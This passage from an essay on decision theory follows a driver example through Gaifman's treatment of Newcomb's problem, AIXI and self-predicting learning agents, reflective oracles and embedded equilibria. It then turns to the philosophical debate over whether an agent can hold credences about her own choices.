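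Gaifman welcomes a similar result in the prisoner's dilemma. In his version, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the cooperator gets 0. Gaifman rejects the argument that identical players should cooperate because they will reason alike. He holds that the argument depends essentially on how each player chooses, and that it undermines itself because a player who concludes that the other will cooperate has a reason to defect.

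He does allow an argument from facts that make no mention of anyone's reasoning. If C₁ and D₁ are one player's acts and C₂ and D₂ the other's, cooperation has the higher expected utility when

P(C₂|C₁) + P(D₂|D₁) > 1.1.

The sum is exactly 1 if the acts are independent. With rewards of 1,000 and 1,001 instead of 10 and 11, it would need to exceed only 1.001. David Lewis thought that even moderately similar players would pass such a low threshold. Gaifman replies that similarity does not make the players' choices dependent. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms will land heads about equally often, but one toss gives no information about the other. Even a correlation of 0.001 would need strong evidence, since it would mean that one coin was influencing the other or that something was influencing both.

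This is right for coins whose bias is known. If the bias is unknown, one coin's toss can be evidence about the other's without any such influence. Suppose both coins come from a mint whose coins either all land heads 90% of the time or all land heads 20% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If one coin lands heads, the other lands heads with probability 0.77, and if one lands tails, the other lands tails with probability 0.72. These probabilities sum to 1.49, well above the threshold. Many tosses would reveal the bias and remove the correlation, but the driver has to choose this morning, without knowing which theory is true.

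She could also reason, in the form that Gaifman allows, that given the traffic figures, whichever route she is on is probably jammed. That statement doesn't mention her choosing, so the acyclicity principle alone does not exclude it. Her judgement that her choice has no bearing on the traffic excludes it.

### What a choice bears on

Gaifman leaves the agent to judge what belongs to the given world. Causation usually settles the question, and past events normally belong. Newcomb's problem is hard for him because the agent's choice is evidence about the contents of the opaque box but does not cause them. If the contents belong to the given world, she must treat them as independent of her choice and should take both boxes. If her choice bears on them, the independence requirement does not apply and she should take only the opaque box.

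Gaifman removes the predictor from the story and has Eve play many times and watch others play. Repeatedly, people who take only the closed box find it full, and people who take both boxes find it empty. Causal reasoning still supports taking both, and Eve's family, who can see inside the closed box but cannot communicate with her, would want her to do so. Gaifman nevertheless decides for one box. He writes that "agency wins" in the conflict between causality and agency, so the contents are not part of the given world even though they lie in the past. *The philosopher's paradox* lists other philosophers who favour one box, including Michael Dummett and, in later work, Spohn.

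Lewis said that people who take both boxes are not to blame for ending up poorer. Gaifman answers that they could take one box next time. He compares them to someone who has seen a coin land tails 90 times in 100 and keeps betting on heads at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical. Gaifman predicts that he would soon switch to one box if the game were real, and he suspects that Lewis would too.

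The comparison is persuasive about someone who refuses to learn from experience, but it weakens the independence condition. Gaifman introduced that condition to stop an agent from treating her choice as evidence about things it does not affect. Yet in Newcomb's problem he lets a strong enough correlation establish that the choice has a bearing on such things. The driver's route can then depend on how strong the correlation has to be, as it did when a clear run on *b* was worth 15, but the acyclicity principle does not specify the required strength.

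The driver could use Gaifman's repeated trials to find out whether to treat the traffic as given. She would choose her route by deliberation on many mornings, in towns of both kinds, and see whether the jams follow her choices. If they do, she should treat her choice as bearing on the traffic. If she meets jams no more often on the route she picks, she should treat the traffic as given. For a decision she makes only once, she has no such record and must rely on a causal judgement.

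## 2000: learning agents that take their own actions as inputs

A driver who learns over many mornings, as in Gaifman's repeated trials, has a record of her routes and the traffic she met. She needs a rule for which entries count as evidence about her theories. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave an influential answer with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that considers every environment a program could describe. Under his rule, only observations count as evidence. The agent's theories take its own actions as inputs and don't assign them probabilities.

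### Counting observations but not actions

At each step AIXI acts and then receives an observation, which includes a reward. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) writes a theory as ρ(*q*₁, …, *q*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ), the probability of a series of observations given that the agent has chosen a series of actions. If *w*(ν) is the agent's credence in theory ν, then after action *a* and observation *e* it becomes

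*w*(ν) × ν(*e* | history, *a*) / ξ(*e* | history, *a*),

where ξ is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by credence. The agent begins by favouring simple theories, halving a theory's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program for it. It then plans the actions with the highest expected total reward according to ξ. The model of Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson updates in the same way, with a smaller set of theories.

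A *joint* model also multiplies each credence by the probability that the theory gave to the action. Suppose the driver must book her route several days ahead, one day at a time, and sees no traffic while she books. The town has the same type every day. She books *a* three times.

| Bookings of *a* so far | Credence in T1, actions as inputs | Credence in T1, joint model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
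| 1 | 0.5 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.989 |

The last figure is 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.2³) = 0.729 / 0.737. With the joint model, she is almost certain after three bookings that *a* is jammed, although she has seen no cars.

### How an agent can mislead itself

She would not book *a* three times if she used the joint model and ranked the routes by her latest credence in T1. She books *a* for the first day because 6 is more than 5. Her credence in T1 rises to 0.82, so she books *b* for the second day. That booking is eight times as probable under T2, so her credence falls to 0.36 and she returns to *a*. Booking *a* raises it to 0.72, and booking *b* again lowers it to 0.24. She can continue switching indefinitely, with her credence moving between about 0.13 and 0.84, without learning anything about the roads.

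Her bookings are not evidence of which kind of town she is in, because her arithmetic would have led to the same bookings in either. She mistakenly treats *a* as four and a half times as probable under T1, but that ratio describes people who choose in some other way. Ortega and colleagues warned in 2021 that an agent can mislead itself by treating its own actions as evidence. AIXI avoids this because its credences change only after it observes something.

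The exclusion leads to the wrong credence when actions do reveal something. If the driver had made her three bookings half asleep, following a habit she shares with her neighbours, the right credence would be 0.989, but AIXI's rule would still give 0.5.

### Worlds that contain other learners

A larger problem arises when other agents are trying to predict the learner. To predict those agents, the learner must work out what they expect it to do, but its theories do not describe the learner itself.

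The usual guarantee for this kind of learning requires the true process to be among the theories, with positive weight. The agent's predictions then almost surely converge to the true probabilities, even if the environment keeps changing. The expected total loss over the agent's whole life, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ *w*, where *w* is the true theory's starting weight. For a weight of 1/1,000, this limit is about ten bits.

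The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this to games in 1993 and called the condition a "grain of truth". Kalai and Lehrer proved, as Meulemans and colleagues recount, that players of a repeated game who satisfy this condition and choose their best replies eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The condition is hard to meet because each player's beliefs affect the strategy that the other has to predict. Suppose Ann has a list of strategies that Bob might follow, and Bob has a list for Ann. Ann works out her best strategy from her list, but it may not be on Bob's. If Bob adds it, his own best strategy may change to one that Ann has not listed. If she adds that, her best strategy may change again to one missing from Bob's list. Each player's list needs to include the best strategy that the other would choose using their own list. John Nachbar and other economists found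 that this is very hard to achieve with large collections of strategies.

AIXI's theories cover every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, but no such program can reproduce AIXI's own choices. Its theories therefore leave out any world that contains a second AIXI. The convergence theorem does not apply to the pair, and they may never learn to predict each other.

### Oracles that answer at random

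Programs that try to predict each other face a similar regress. If programs A and B each predict the other by running it, neither finishes. And if a program could always find out its own output, someone could write it to return the opposite, which would be a contradiction.

Fallenstein and colleagues removed both obstacles in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle here is an idealised device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

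Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes makes the probability 0 and a definite no makes it 1, so either answer is wrong. The oracle must therefore answer by tossing a fair coin. This makes the probability exactly 1/2, the case in which the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The contrarian driver, for whom no published forecast was correct, behaves like this program.

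The driver with two theories can use the oracle too. She asks whether her probability of taking *a* exceeds 43/70, the value at which her preference switches, then takes *b* if the answer is yes and *a* if it is no. The oracle has to answer yes with probability 27/70, so she takes *a* with probability 43/70. She had no reason to pick the right odds in the earlier forecasting problem, but here the oracle supplies them and she only has to follow a definite rule.

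A fixed-point argument shows that reflective oracles exist. No ordinary program can compute one exactly, but a program can approach some of them in the limit. Leike and colleagues used them in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), where the theories are programs with access to such an oracle. The best strategies based on these theories are themselves among the theories. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent with these theories has a grain of truth even when its environment contains "other Bayesian agents of equal power".

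Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical. They also show that an agent with a grain of truth may still play badly in an unknown environment. It does better with a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a theory at random according to its credences and acts for a while as though that theory were true. If all the agents use such a method, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The agents don't need beliefs about their own actions, which remain inputs.

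### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions. It has one set of credences about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it acts. It updates the first set only on observations and the second only on its actions.

For the driver, this means splitting T1 into a claim about herself, that she takes *a* with probability 0.9, and a claim about the traffic, that *a* is jammed. She splits T2 the same way and treats her habits and the traffic as independent, which is a form of Gaifman's independence condition that allows her to learn. After booking *a* three times, she is 98.9% confident that she has the 0.9 habit and still 50% confident that *a* is jammed.

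Self-AIXI needs much less planning than AIXI because it predicts its own behaviour. AIXI plans its whole future, whereas Self-AIXI looks only for the best next action, assuming it will then behave as it predicts. Its record contains many cases where the action it chose improved on the one it had predicted, so it can learn to expect more such improvements, and its forecasts of its later behaviour get better.

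Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but assumed its actual policy was among the ones it considered. Wyeth and colleagues, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), used reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its policy are consistent. Meulemans and colleagues independently reached a similar result.

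Catt and colleagues also needed to assume that the agent's forecasts of its later behaviour are not much further from optimal after an unusual action than after an ordinary one. They conjectured that this would hold for all reasonable collections of theories, but Meulemans and colleagues construct a counterexample in which Self-AIXI never becomes optimal by its own standards, although its true situation is among its theories. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also calls the assumptions behind the original proof unjustified, crediting the point to Wyeth. It proposes that the agent occasionally act at random, and proves that this version becomes approximately optimal in the long run without those assumptions.

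### Beliefs about universes that include the agent

Meulemans and colleagues drop the separation between the two sets of credences. Their agents hold beliefs over *universes*, each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations. The driver's T1 and T2, as she first stated them, are universes in this sense.

The agent's overall forecast ρ is the mixture of all the universes, weighted by credence. At each step it updates twice. When it takes action *a*, its credence in universe λ changes from *w*(λ) to

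*w*(λ) × λ(*a* | history) / ρ(*a* | history),

and when it observes *e*, it multiplies the result by λ(*e* | history, *a*) / ρ(*e* | history, *a*). Although ρ appears in the rule for updating ρ, the definition isn't circular, because each update uses only forecasts based on a shorter history.

The ratio of an agent's credence in a universe to the product of its separate credences in that universe's policy and environment measures how strongly the agent links itself to its environment. The driver has a credence of 0.5 in T1, in the 0.9 habit and in the jam on *a*, so the ratio is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2, or one bit. If T1 is true, her total expected loss is at most one bit with the linked beliefs, and at most two bits if she treats habit and traffic as independent. She gains from the link only if habits and traffic are in fact correlated. An agent whose initial beliefs contain no such link behaves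 exactly like one that treats its actions as inputs.

Planning requires a further choice, because ρ forecasts the agent's actions and planning means considering alternatives to them. Meulemans and colleagues replace the forecast of the agent's actions with a candidate policy π and keep the forecast of each observation given the history and the action. The probability of a history under π is then the product, over all steps, of

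π(*a* | history) × ρ(*e* | history, *a*).

The agent adopts the policy with the highest expected reward under these probabilities. The second factor includes whatever the action indicates about the universe, so the agent applies evidential decision theory to a sequence of choices. For one journey, the driver gets Jeffrey's values of 2.18 for *a* and 1.11 for *b*, rather than the 6 and 5 of causal decision theory.

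They give two reasons for this rule: it gives agents new ways to cooperate, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Both are reasons to study the rule, but neither shows that it is rational. They later argue for the rule more directly, on the grounds that an intervention represents a force from outside the system, and an agent that belongs to the universe it models is not such a force. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still deny that the driver should choose a route because of what it indicates about traffic she cannot affect.

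### When the forecasts come true

Planning this way does not stop the driver from wavering over her bookings. If she considers each day's payoff separately, she books *a* for the first day. For the second, *b* is worth 3.60 and *a* only 0.56, so she books *b*. For the third, *a* is worth 3.40 and *b* only 0.66, so she books *a* again.

T1 and T2 both describe someone who picks *a* at random with a fixed probability each day, but she follows a definite rule. Neither universe contains the driver doing the calculating, so she has no grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter found a related failure in *joint AIXI*, which also predicts actions and observations together but uses only ordinary programs as theories. Its theories don't include its own behaviour, and it fails to learn some sequences.

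Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent gives positive weight to the actual universe, which combines the real environment with the agent's own policy, its predictions of its observations and actions almost surely converge to the true probabilities. They use reflective oracles to build a collection of universes that meets this condition. They also develop an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which works for agents that approximate the best policy ever more closely.

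In repeated games, such agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each player's policy is best according to her own beliefs, including her beliefs about any link between her actions and the others', and those beliefs closely match what happens.

The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two agents with the same beliefs each care only about the current round. The payoffs are the same as in Ann and Bob's game. Each agent initially gives some credence to the other being an exact copy of itself, and the rest to the other being unrelated. Suppose the credence in a copy is 0.25, and an unrelated player who has defected so far has a 50% chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds.

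| Rounds in which both have defected | Probability that an unrelated player would have defected each time | Credence that the other is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 | Cooperate |

If an agent cooperates, the probability that the other does too rises by exactly the first agent's credence that the other is its copy. Cooperation has the higher expected utility once that increase exceeds 1/2, so both agents start cooperating in the third round and continue from then on. If their initial credence is too low, they defect forever, which is also an equilibrium. Their starting beliefs therefore determine which equilibrium they reach.

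Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high starting credence that two agents are copies, because a program for a universe with two copies of one agent is shorter than a program for a universe with two different agents. They prove that starting weights based on program length always create some link between agent and environment, whichever programming language is used. But the proof does not determine how strong the link should be between two particular players.

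An agent that treats its actions as inputs can reach the same cooperation if one of its theories describes an environment that copies whatever it does. It then believes that its cooperation *causes* the other player's, which is false in this game, but its forecasts during play are just as accurate. Neither player can learn which belief is right by observing what happens when both cooperate.

### A truth that depends on the prior

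Meulemans and colleagues point out that, unlike in AIXI's case, the true environment of an agent inside its universe depends on the weights the agent starts with, because those weights affect the agent's policy, which is part of that environment.

A single choice by the driver illustrates this. Suppose she divides her belief equally among T1, T2 and two further theories, both of which predict with certainty that she will take *b*. According to one, *a* is jammed, and according to the other, *b* is. Then *a* is still worth 2.18, since only T1 and T2 allow it, but *b* is now worth 3.79, so she takes *b*. If the two extra theories had instead predicted with certainty that she would take *a*, then *a* would have been worth 4.65 and *b* 1.11, and she would have taken *a*. Either pair of theories predicts her choice correctly if she starts out giving that pair half her belief.

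The convergence theorem therefore does not guarantee that a driver whose forecasts of herself come true has discovered a fact that existed before she formed beliefs about it. Meulemans and colleagues write that their agents behave as if their actions decided which universe they live in. While the evidence is consistent with several universes, an agent chooses the action that shifts its credence towards the more rewarding ones, even though, in the driver's case, her choice does not change the traffic.

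### Actions with probability zero

To plan, an agent needs a forecast for every available action, including those it will not take. If ρ gives an action probability zero, the forecast of what would follow is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require ρ to give every possible history a positive probability, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy this condition.

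This works at any finite time, but an agent that always acts the same way approaches certainty about what it will do. For this case they define the missing forecast as the limit of a sequence of forecasts that give every action some probability, as Spohn did for players who are certain to cooperate.

Different series can give different answers. Suppose the driver becomes certain that she takes *a* as ε, the probability that she takes *b*, shrinks to zero. Then *b* is worth 1.11 if a ninth of ε goes to towns where *a* is jammed, and 9 if nine-tenths of it does. Both series end in the same certainty about her choice and can end in the same beliefs about the traffic, and she can't decide between them from anything she observes while taking *a*.

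Their *embedded equilibrium* removes this freedom by giving all the players the same distribution over the allowed universes, which fixes what follows from an excluded action. This makes departures comparable across players, but someone has to supply the distribution. In the prisoner's dilemma, the distribution supports cooperation if Bob's choice follows Ann's in it, and defection otherwise.

When rewards are also uncertain, subjective equilibrium places almost no restriction on policies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that *any* definite set of policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, a driver who always takes *a* might believe that if she took *b*, she would turn out to be in a town where every road is jammed. She would keep taking *a* and never see evidence against this belief. An agent that treats its actions as inputs can get stuck in a similar way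 if it believes that changing its action would *cause* disaster, whereas an agent inside its universe can get stuck merely by taking the change as a bad sign.

Starting weights matter greatly even for AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a world in which AIXI's first action leads to permanent misery and any other first action leads to permanent bliss. AIXI scores close to zero on a measure of intelligence that puts nearly all its weight on that world. The paper also shows that for any policy a program can carry out, even doing nothing, some choice of weights makes it almost the best policy. All these weightings still give every theory positive weight, so a grain of truth does not ensure good choices.

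One remedy is to take occasional random actions, as the 2026 version of Self-AIXI does. A driver who let a coin pick her route on one morning in twenty would eventually see what *b* was like, and the coin's picks would not mislead her about her habits. But Meulemans and colleagues warn that random exploration can permanently disable an agent, and in a world like Leike and Hutter's, a single random action could do this.

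## 2002: whether one can predict a choice while making it

Meulemans and colleagues' learning agents predict their next action while planning it. Many philosophers doubt that a person can do this. The doubt is older than Spohn's and Levi's papers, and at first it was only about whether a person could be certain of her choice while making it. In 2002 Rabinowicz and Joyce each published a reply to Levi. Since then the debate has been about what a decision is and how someone making one knows what she will do.

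### Knowing the result in advance

Rabinowicz starts with Kant, who thought we could still call a man free even if we could predict his conduct as certainly as an eclipse. Kant held that anyone could view any action either as an event in nature or as a free choice. Later philosophers tied freedom to the point of view of the person deciding, and concluded that she cannot predict her own choice, though an observer can.

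Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that a person can become certain of what she will do either from evidence about herself or by making up her mind. They thought that if she relied on evidence alone, she would be treating the act as not fully in her power. Carl Ginet went further in 1962, arguing that if someone claimed to know what she would decide and then set about making up her mind, either her claim or her deliberation would make no sense. He inferred that decisions have no causes, since anything with a cause can in principle be foreseen. This inference is weak because other people might foresee a decision from its causes even if the person making it could not.

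Levi argued that an act is not an option for an agent who is certain she won't do it, even if she has the power to do it and would prefer it. This departs from ordinary usage, in which a man who is certain he won't resign still has the option of resigning.

Levi also explains in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* why he requires only that each option be a serious possibility, rather than forbidding every probability of one or zero. The driver may be certain that she will take *a* or *b*, which is a trivial prediction of her choice. A probability of zero also does not always rule something out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads won't settle at one half is zero, but it is still possible.

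A ban on certainty hardly affects the driver. Her theories could make her certain of *a* only if both gave it a probability of 1. Taking *a* would then be no evidence about the traffic, so the routes would stay at 6 and 5. If she were nearly certain of *a*, taking it would be only weak evidence. For example, if she is evenly split between two theories that together make *a* 99% probable, taking *a* can change her credence in either by only about half a percentage point.

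### From no certainty to no probability

To extend the ban from certainty to every probability, Levi needs a reason to think that any probability an agent had for her options would turn into certainty. His betting argument supplies one, and the whole derivation rests on four assumptions:

- An act is an option only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility.
- Her credence that she will perform an act is her betting rate for it.
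- She is certain that whatever combination of act and bet she chooses will happen.
- The rules of rational choice sometimes exclude an act that is open to her.

His bet on the act she prefers then makes her certain that she will perform it, so the rules of choice have no options left to exclude. Levi avoids this by denying that she can have a credence about her own choice, so on his view the driver must set aside her credence of 0.55.

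The derivation fails if some credences are not betting rates, which Levi allows. It also doesn't cover ties. Rabinowicz objects that if two acts were equally good, the argument would give each of them a probability of 1, which is impossible. Levi answers that the agent would pay the full prize only for a bet that she will do one or the other. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't determine how her credence divides between the two. When the driver reaches the resting point of Skyrms's model, her credence in *a* is 43/70 and both routes are worth 60/11. Levi can derive only that she is certain to take *a* or *b*, which he already allows. This argument therefore doesn't justify forbidding a credence of 43/70, though he would still forbid it.

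### Joyce on beliefs that make themselves true

Levi had complained that causal decision theory makes an agent predict her own act, and Joyce replied that it does not. The theory's formula, as given in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009), has no term for the probability of the act. But the formula does use the driver's credences in T1 and T2, which are still tied to her credence in *a*.

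Joyce has a different reason for wanting agents to have act credences. Liu and Price report that he thinks an agent needs them to understand how her acts come about. She regards an act as under her control if deciding on it would make her do it and deciding against it would make her not do it, a condition Joyce calls Efficacy. If the driver is certain that Efficacy holds, her probability of taking *a* is 1 given that she decides on it and 0 given that she decides against it. Her credence that she will take *a* therefore equals her credence that she will decide on *a*, so she cannot have one without the other.

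According to Joyce, beliefs about one's own decisions are unusual because, under the right conditions, having them makes them true. While the driver deliberates, her confidence that she will decide on *a* rises and falls with how good *a* looks, and when she becomes certain, she has decided. Joyce concludes that her beliefs about her act need not fit the evidence she had beforehand. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis and limits it to acts that an agent is deciding on now and thinks depend only on her decision.

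On this view, the driver's decision replaces her 0.55 with 1. It is less clear whether she may start from 0.55. Liu and Price raise the question with a coin whose faces read "The result is Heads" and "The result is Tails". Whichever face lands upwards will be correct, but people can still have evidence about the toss beforehand. Similarly, the driver's belief will support itself once she forms it, but that does not cancel the evidence she has before then. Joyce's argument does not seem to rule out her 0.55 before she decides.

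It is harder to say what happens to her other beliefs when she decides. If she keeps her credences in T1 given each act, as in Skyrms's model, her credence in T1 becomes 9/11 when she becomes certain of *a* and 1/9 when she becomes certain of *b*. So if she is free to become certain of either route, she is also free to choose between two opinions about the traffic, although the traffic is not up to her. Spohn's ban on act credences extended to her theories, and Joyce's permission does too unless something breaks the connection between her credences in acts and in theories.

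Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, offers a possible way to break it. He argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her act that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. The driver's certainty would then come from her decision rather than her resemblance to other drivers, so her credence in T1 could stay at 0.5. This is plausible if she decides by comparing 6 with 5, but less so if a habit she shares with her neighbours helped to produce the decision. In his later discussion of the shooting case, Joyce himself treats an agent's growing confidence that she will shoot as evidence that she has the lesion.

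### Velleman's epistemic freedom

Joyce's account owes much to the philosopher David Velleman. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman treats an intention as a belief that one will do something because one has that very belief.

Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, gives the example of Tamsin, who can't decide whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Velleman thinks that agents want to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, so they are inclined to do what they expect. If Tamsin's other motives are nearly balanced, expecting to do either one is enough to make her do it, so whichever belief she forms will be correct. Velleman infers that she is entitled to form either belief, even if all her evidence supports the other, and he calls this entitlement epistemic freedom. He compares her to a doctor who tells a nurse where to take a patient. The doctor would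 be right whatever destination he named, even if he already knew where the patient would go.

In the version Joyce shares with the philosopher Jenann Ismael, the belief is about the decision, and forming the belief *is* deciding. They compare this to promising, where saying "I promise" makes it true that one has promised.

Fernandes objects that a belief may be justified once someone has it, even if forming it was not justified. She adapts an example of Rae Langton's about a boy, Carlo, who is wondering what Santa will bring him. His mother finds out what he expects and, within reason, buys it. Carlo has noticed that such expectations always come true, and if he expected a toy bear he would get one. But he has no more reason to expect a bear than anything else, so simply choosing to expect one would be wishful thinking. Learning that his mother buys the presents would not change this.

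Epistemic freedom also extends to beliefs that are not decisions. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed, she believes it, and because of that belief she goes when she otherwise would not have. Her belief fulfils itself, although she formed it from ordinary evidence. If epistemic freedom explained why decisions feel free, this belief should feel just as free.

Fernandes thinks the underlying fault is an unexplained assumption that people can believe at will. She imagines a man so afraid of crocodiles that he cannot picture himself swimming in a river full of them. He is also so stubborn that he would swim there if he believed he would. The belief would be self-fulfilling, but he cannot form it, so he does not feel free to swim.

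Velleman's account would let the driver disregard her 0.55, because "I'll take *a*" and "I'll take *b*" would each come true if she believed it. Fernandes's criticism seems right here. Before the driver decides, her evidence supports 0.55. She could later have good reason to be certain, but that doesn't justify dropping the figure now.

Fernandes prefers to explain the feeling of freedom by ignorance, drawing on Levi and the philosopher Tomis Kapitan. Tamsin feels free partly because her beliefs leave open what she will decide. But Fernandes sees no need to forbid agents from assigning probabilities to their own choices. An agent can base these on how committed she feels or on other evidence, and they can help her make further plans before she has decided. On this account the driver may keep her 0.55 and use it, for instance, to judge whether to promise a friend a lift from somewhere along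 *a*. If she were certain of taking *a*, she could not still deliberate about it, whereas on Velleman's account she could.

### Looking through the question

Liu and Price defend the exclusion of act credences on different grounds. They start from what the philosopher Roy Edgley called the transparency of one's own thinking. A woman who is asked whether she believed yesterday that it would rain tries to remember what she thought. But if she is asked whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window, because she treats the question as one about the weather.

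Richard Moran extended this from belief to action. When a person asks herself "What am I going to do now?", she normally answers by deliberating about what is worth doing. Her answer gives her knowledge of what she will do, which she can pass on to others. Liu and Price argue that while she is deliberating, she is not treating herself as an object of prediction.

Liu and Price give the example of a guest-house owner who asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He can answer the second question with a prediction. After a week of wrong predictions, she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast *today*. Liu and Price think that for someone who is deciding about today's toast, the second question now only repeats the first. He may also be too sleepy to consider both questions, or his expectations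 may be changing too fast to report, but they think the repetition is the more basic difficulty. A phone that predicted his order from his past habits would not help him answer the second question, because the phone does not share responsibility for his decision.

Liu and Price also reply to Hájek's complaint that credences would mysteriously vanish during deliberation. Suppose Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. She then learns something relevant and spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that time, her 75% is out of date and she has no new credence to replace it. Such gaps are common in anyone who takes time to think. Liu and Price accept that the comparison is imperfect, because Marple has new evidence and someone who begins to deliberate may have none. They rely on transparency to explain the difference.

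In their view, Joyce's quarrel with Levi is largely verbal. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose work in the 1920s founded the modern theory of credence, thought that whether to act was "not … an intellectual problem" for the person deciding. On Ramsey's approach, leaning towards an act is a matter of intention, whereas Joyce counts it as a partial belief. Both sides agree that evidence about what an agent is likely to do does not bind her while she decides.

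For the driver, however, it matters whether her leaning of 0.9 towards *a* is an intention or a credence. An intention of that strength can coexist with a credence of 0.5 in T1. But if the leaning is a credence, and she accepts the figures her theories give for her own case, it commits her to being certain of T1.

Liu and Price would tell the driver to set aside the 0.55. It is no substitute for a decision, and they agree with Joyce that "I'm likely to take *a*, so I should take *a*" is bad reasoning. But the driver reasons that she is likely to take *a* because people like her do, so *a* is probably jammed, so she should take *b*. Her 0.55 also rests on her opinion about the traffic, which she needs in order to judge what is worth doing. To drop the 0.55 and keep that opinion, she must stop applying the 0.9 and 0.2 to herself. Transparency may explain why people do this without noticing,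 but it does not show that a driver's choice is no evidence about similar drivers.

### Certain, with the decision still to make

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft dated April 2026, rejects even the ban on certainty. She distinguishes the question of whether a person *will* do something, which is answered by evidence, from the question of whether *to* do it, which is answered by considerations in favour of doing it. No amount of evidence is a decision, so someone who is certain she will decide to go for a walk still has to decide. Hieronymi argues that she need not become uncertain first.

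Suppose a woman's best friend is sure that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgement, so she is sure too. But she has not yet made this momentous decision, because she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, her trust in the prediction should only grow.

Hieronymi considers the objection that the woman can be certain only because she has already decided, which would make her certainty "practical knowledge", the knowledge people have of their acts by deciding on them. Hieronymi grants that this may happen when someone predicts her choice by going over her own reasons, since she may well end up deciding. But the objection does not fit the woman in the example, whose certainty rests on her friend's word.

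The opponent may also argue that a deliberator must regard the future as open, which she cannot do if she is certain of it. Hieronymi answers that she only has to regard the future as depending on her decision. Someone with a 30% chance of developing an illness that nothing can prevent is uncertain about the outcome but has nothing to decide. The woman in the example is in the reverse position, because she is certain that she will adopt, and her certainty rests partly on her expectation that she will decide to. She also doesn't have to imagine a future in which she doesn't adopt, just as a person can settle that two times two is four without imagining that it isn't.

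In a more fanciful case, a man pays neuroscientists to ensure that he decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning he decides to stay on the couch but remains confident that the neuroscientists will change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks he may as well go, and goes. The opponent must claim that he had lost his confidence, or lost sight of it, by the time he decided to go. Hieronymi finds this claim neither natural nor necessary.

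The friend's testimony is the better example, since one might doubt that a decision produced by a brain implant is really the man's own. It also directly challenges Levi. He could insist that a woman who is certain she will adopt has no other option, but she would still have to weigh the reasons before she could decide. His sense of "option" is therefore a poor guide to what a person can deliberate about.

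On Hieronymi's view, the driver may keep her 0.55 probability of choosing *a* while she decides, and could even be certain of it. Suppose neuroscientists guarantee that she will decide on *a* whichever theory is true. Taking *a* is then no evidence about the traffic, so *a* is still worth 6 and *b* is worth 5. She can be certain that she will choose *a* and still choose it because it is worth more.

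If the prediction comes from a friend who is never wrong about her and who knows that she shares her neighbours' habits, she is just as certain of *a*, but her credence in T1 rises to 9/11 and *b* looks better by six units. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) notes that a contrarian who defies every prediction could also be his own predictor. The driver has the same difficulty, even though she has no wish to defy predictions.

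Hieronymi calls a case "unhappy" when someone predicts that they will do something other than what they would have themselves do. Professor Procrastinate knows that he ought to write a review and that he won't. He can raise the stakes with a side bet, or decline the invitation, because his reasons for writing the review stay the same whatever he predicts. The driver cannot plan around her prediction, because her reason for taking *b* is that she expects to take *a*, and she loses that reason if she acts on it.
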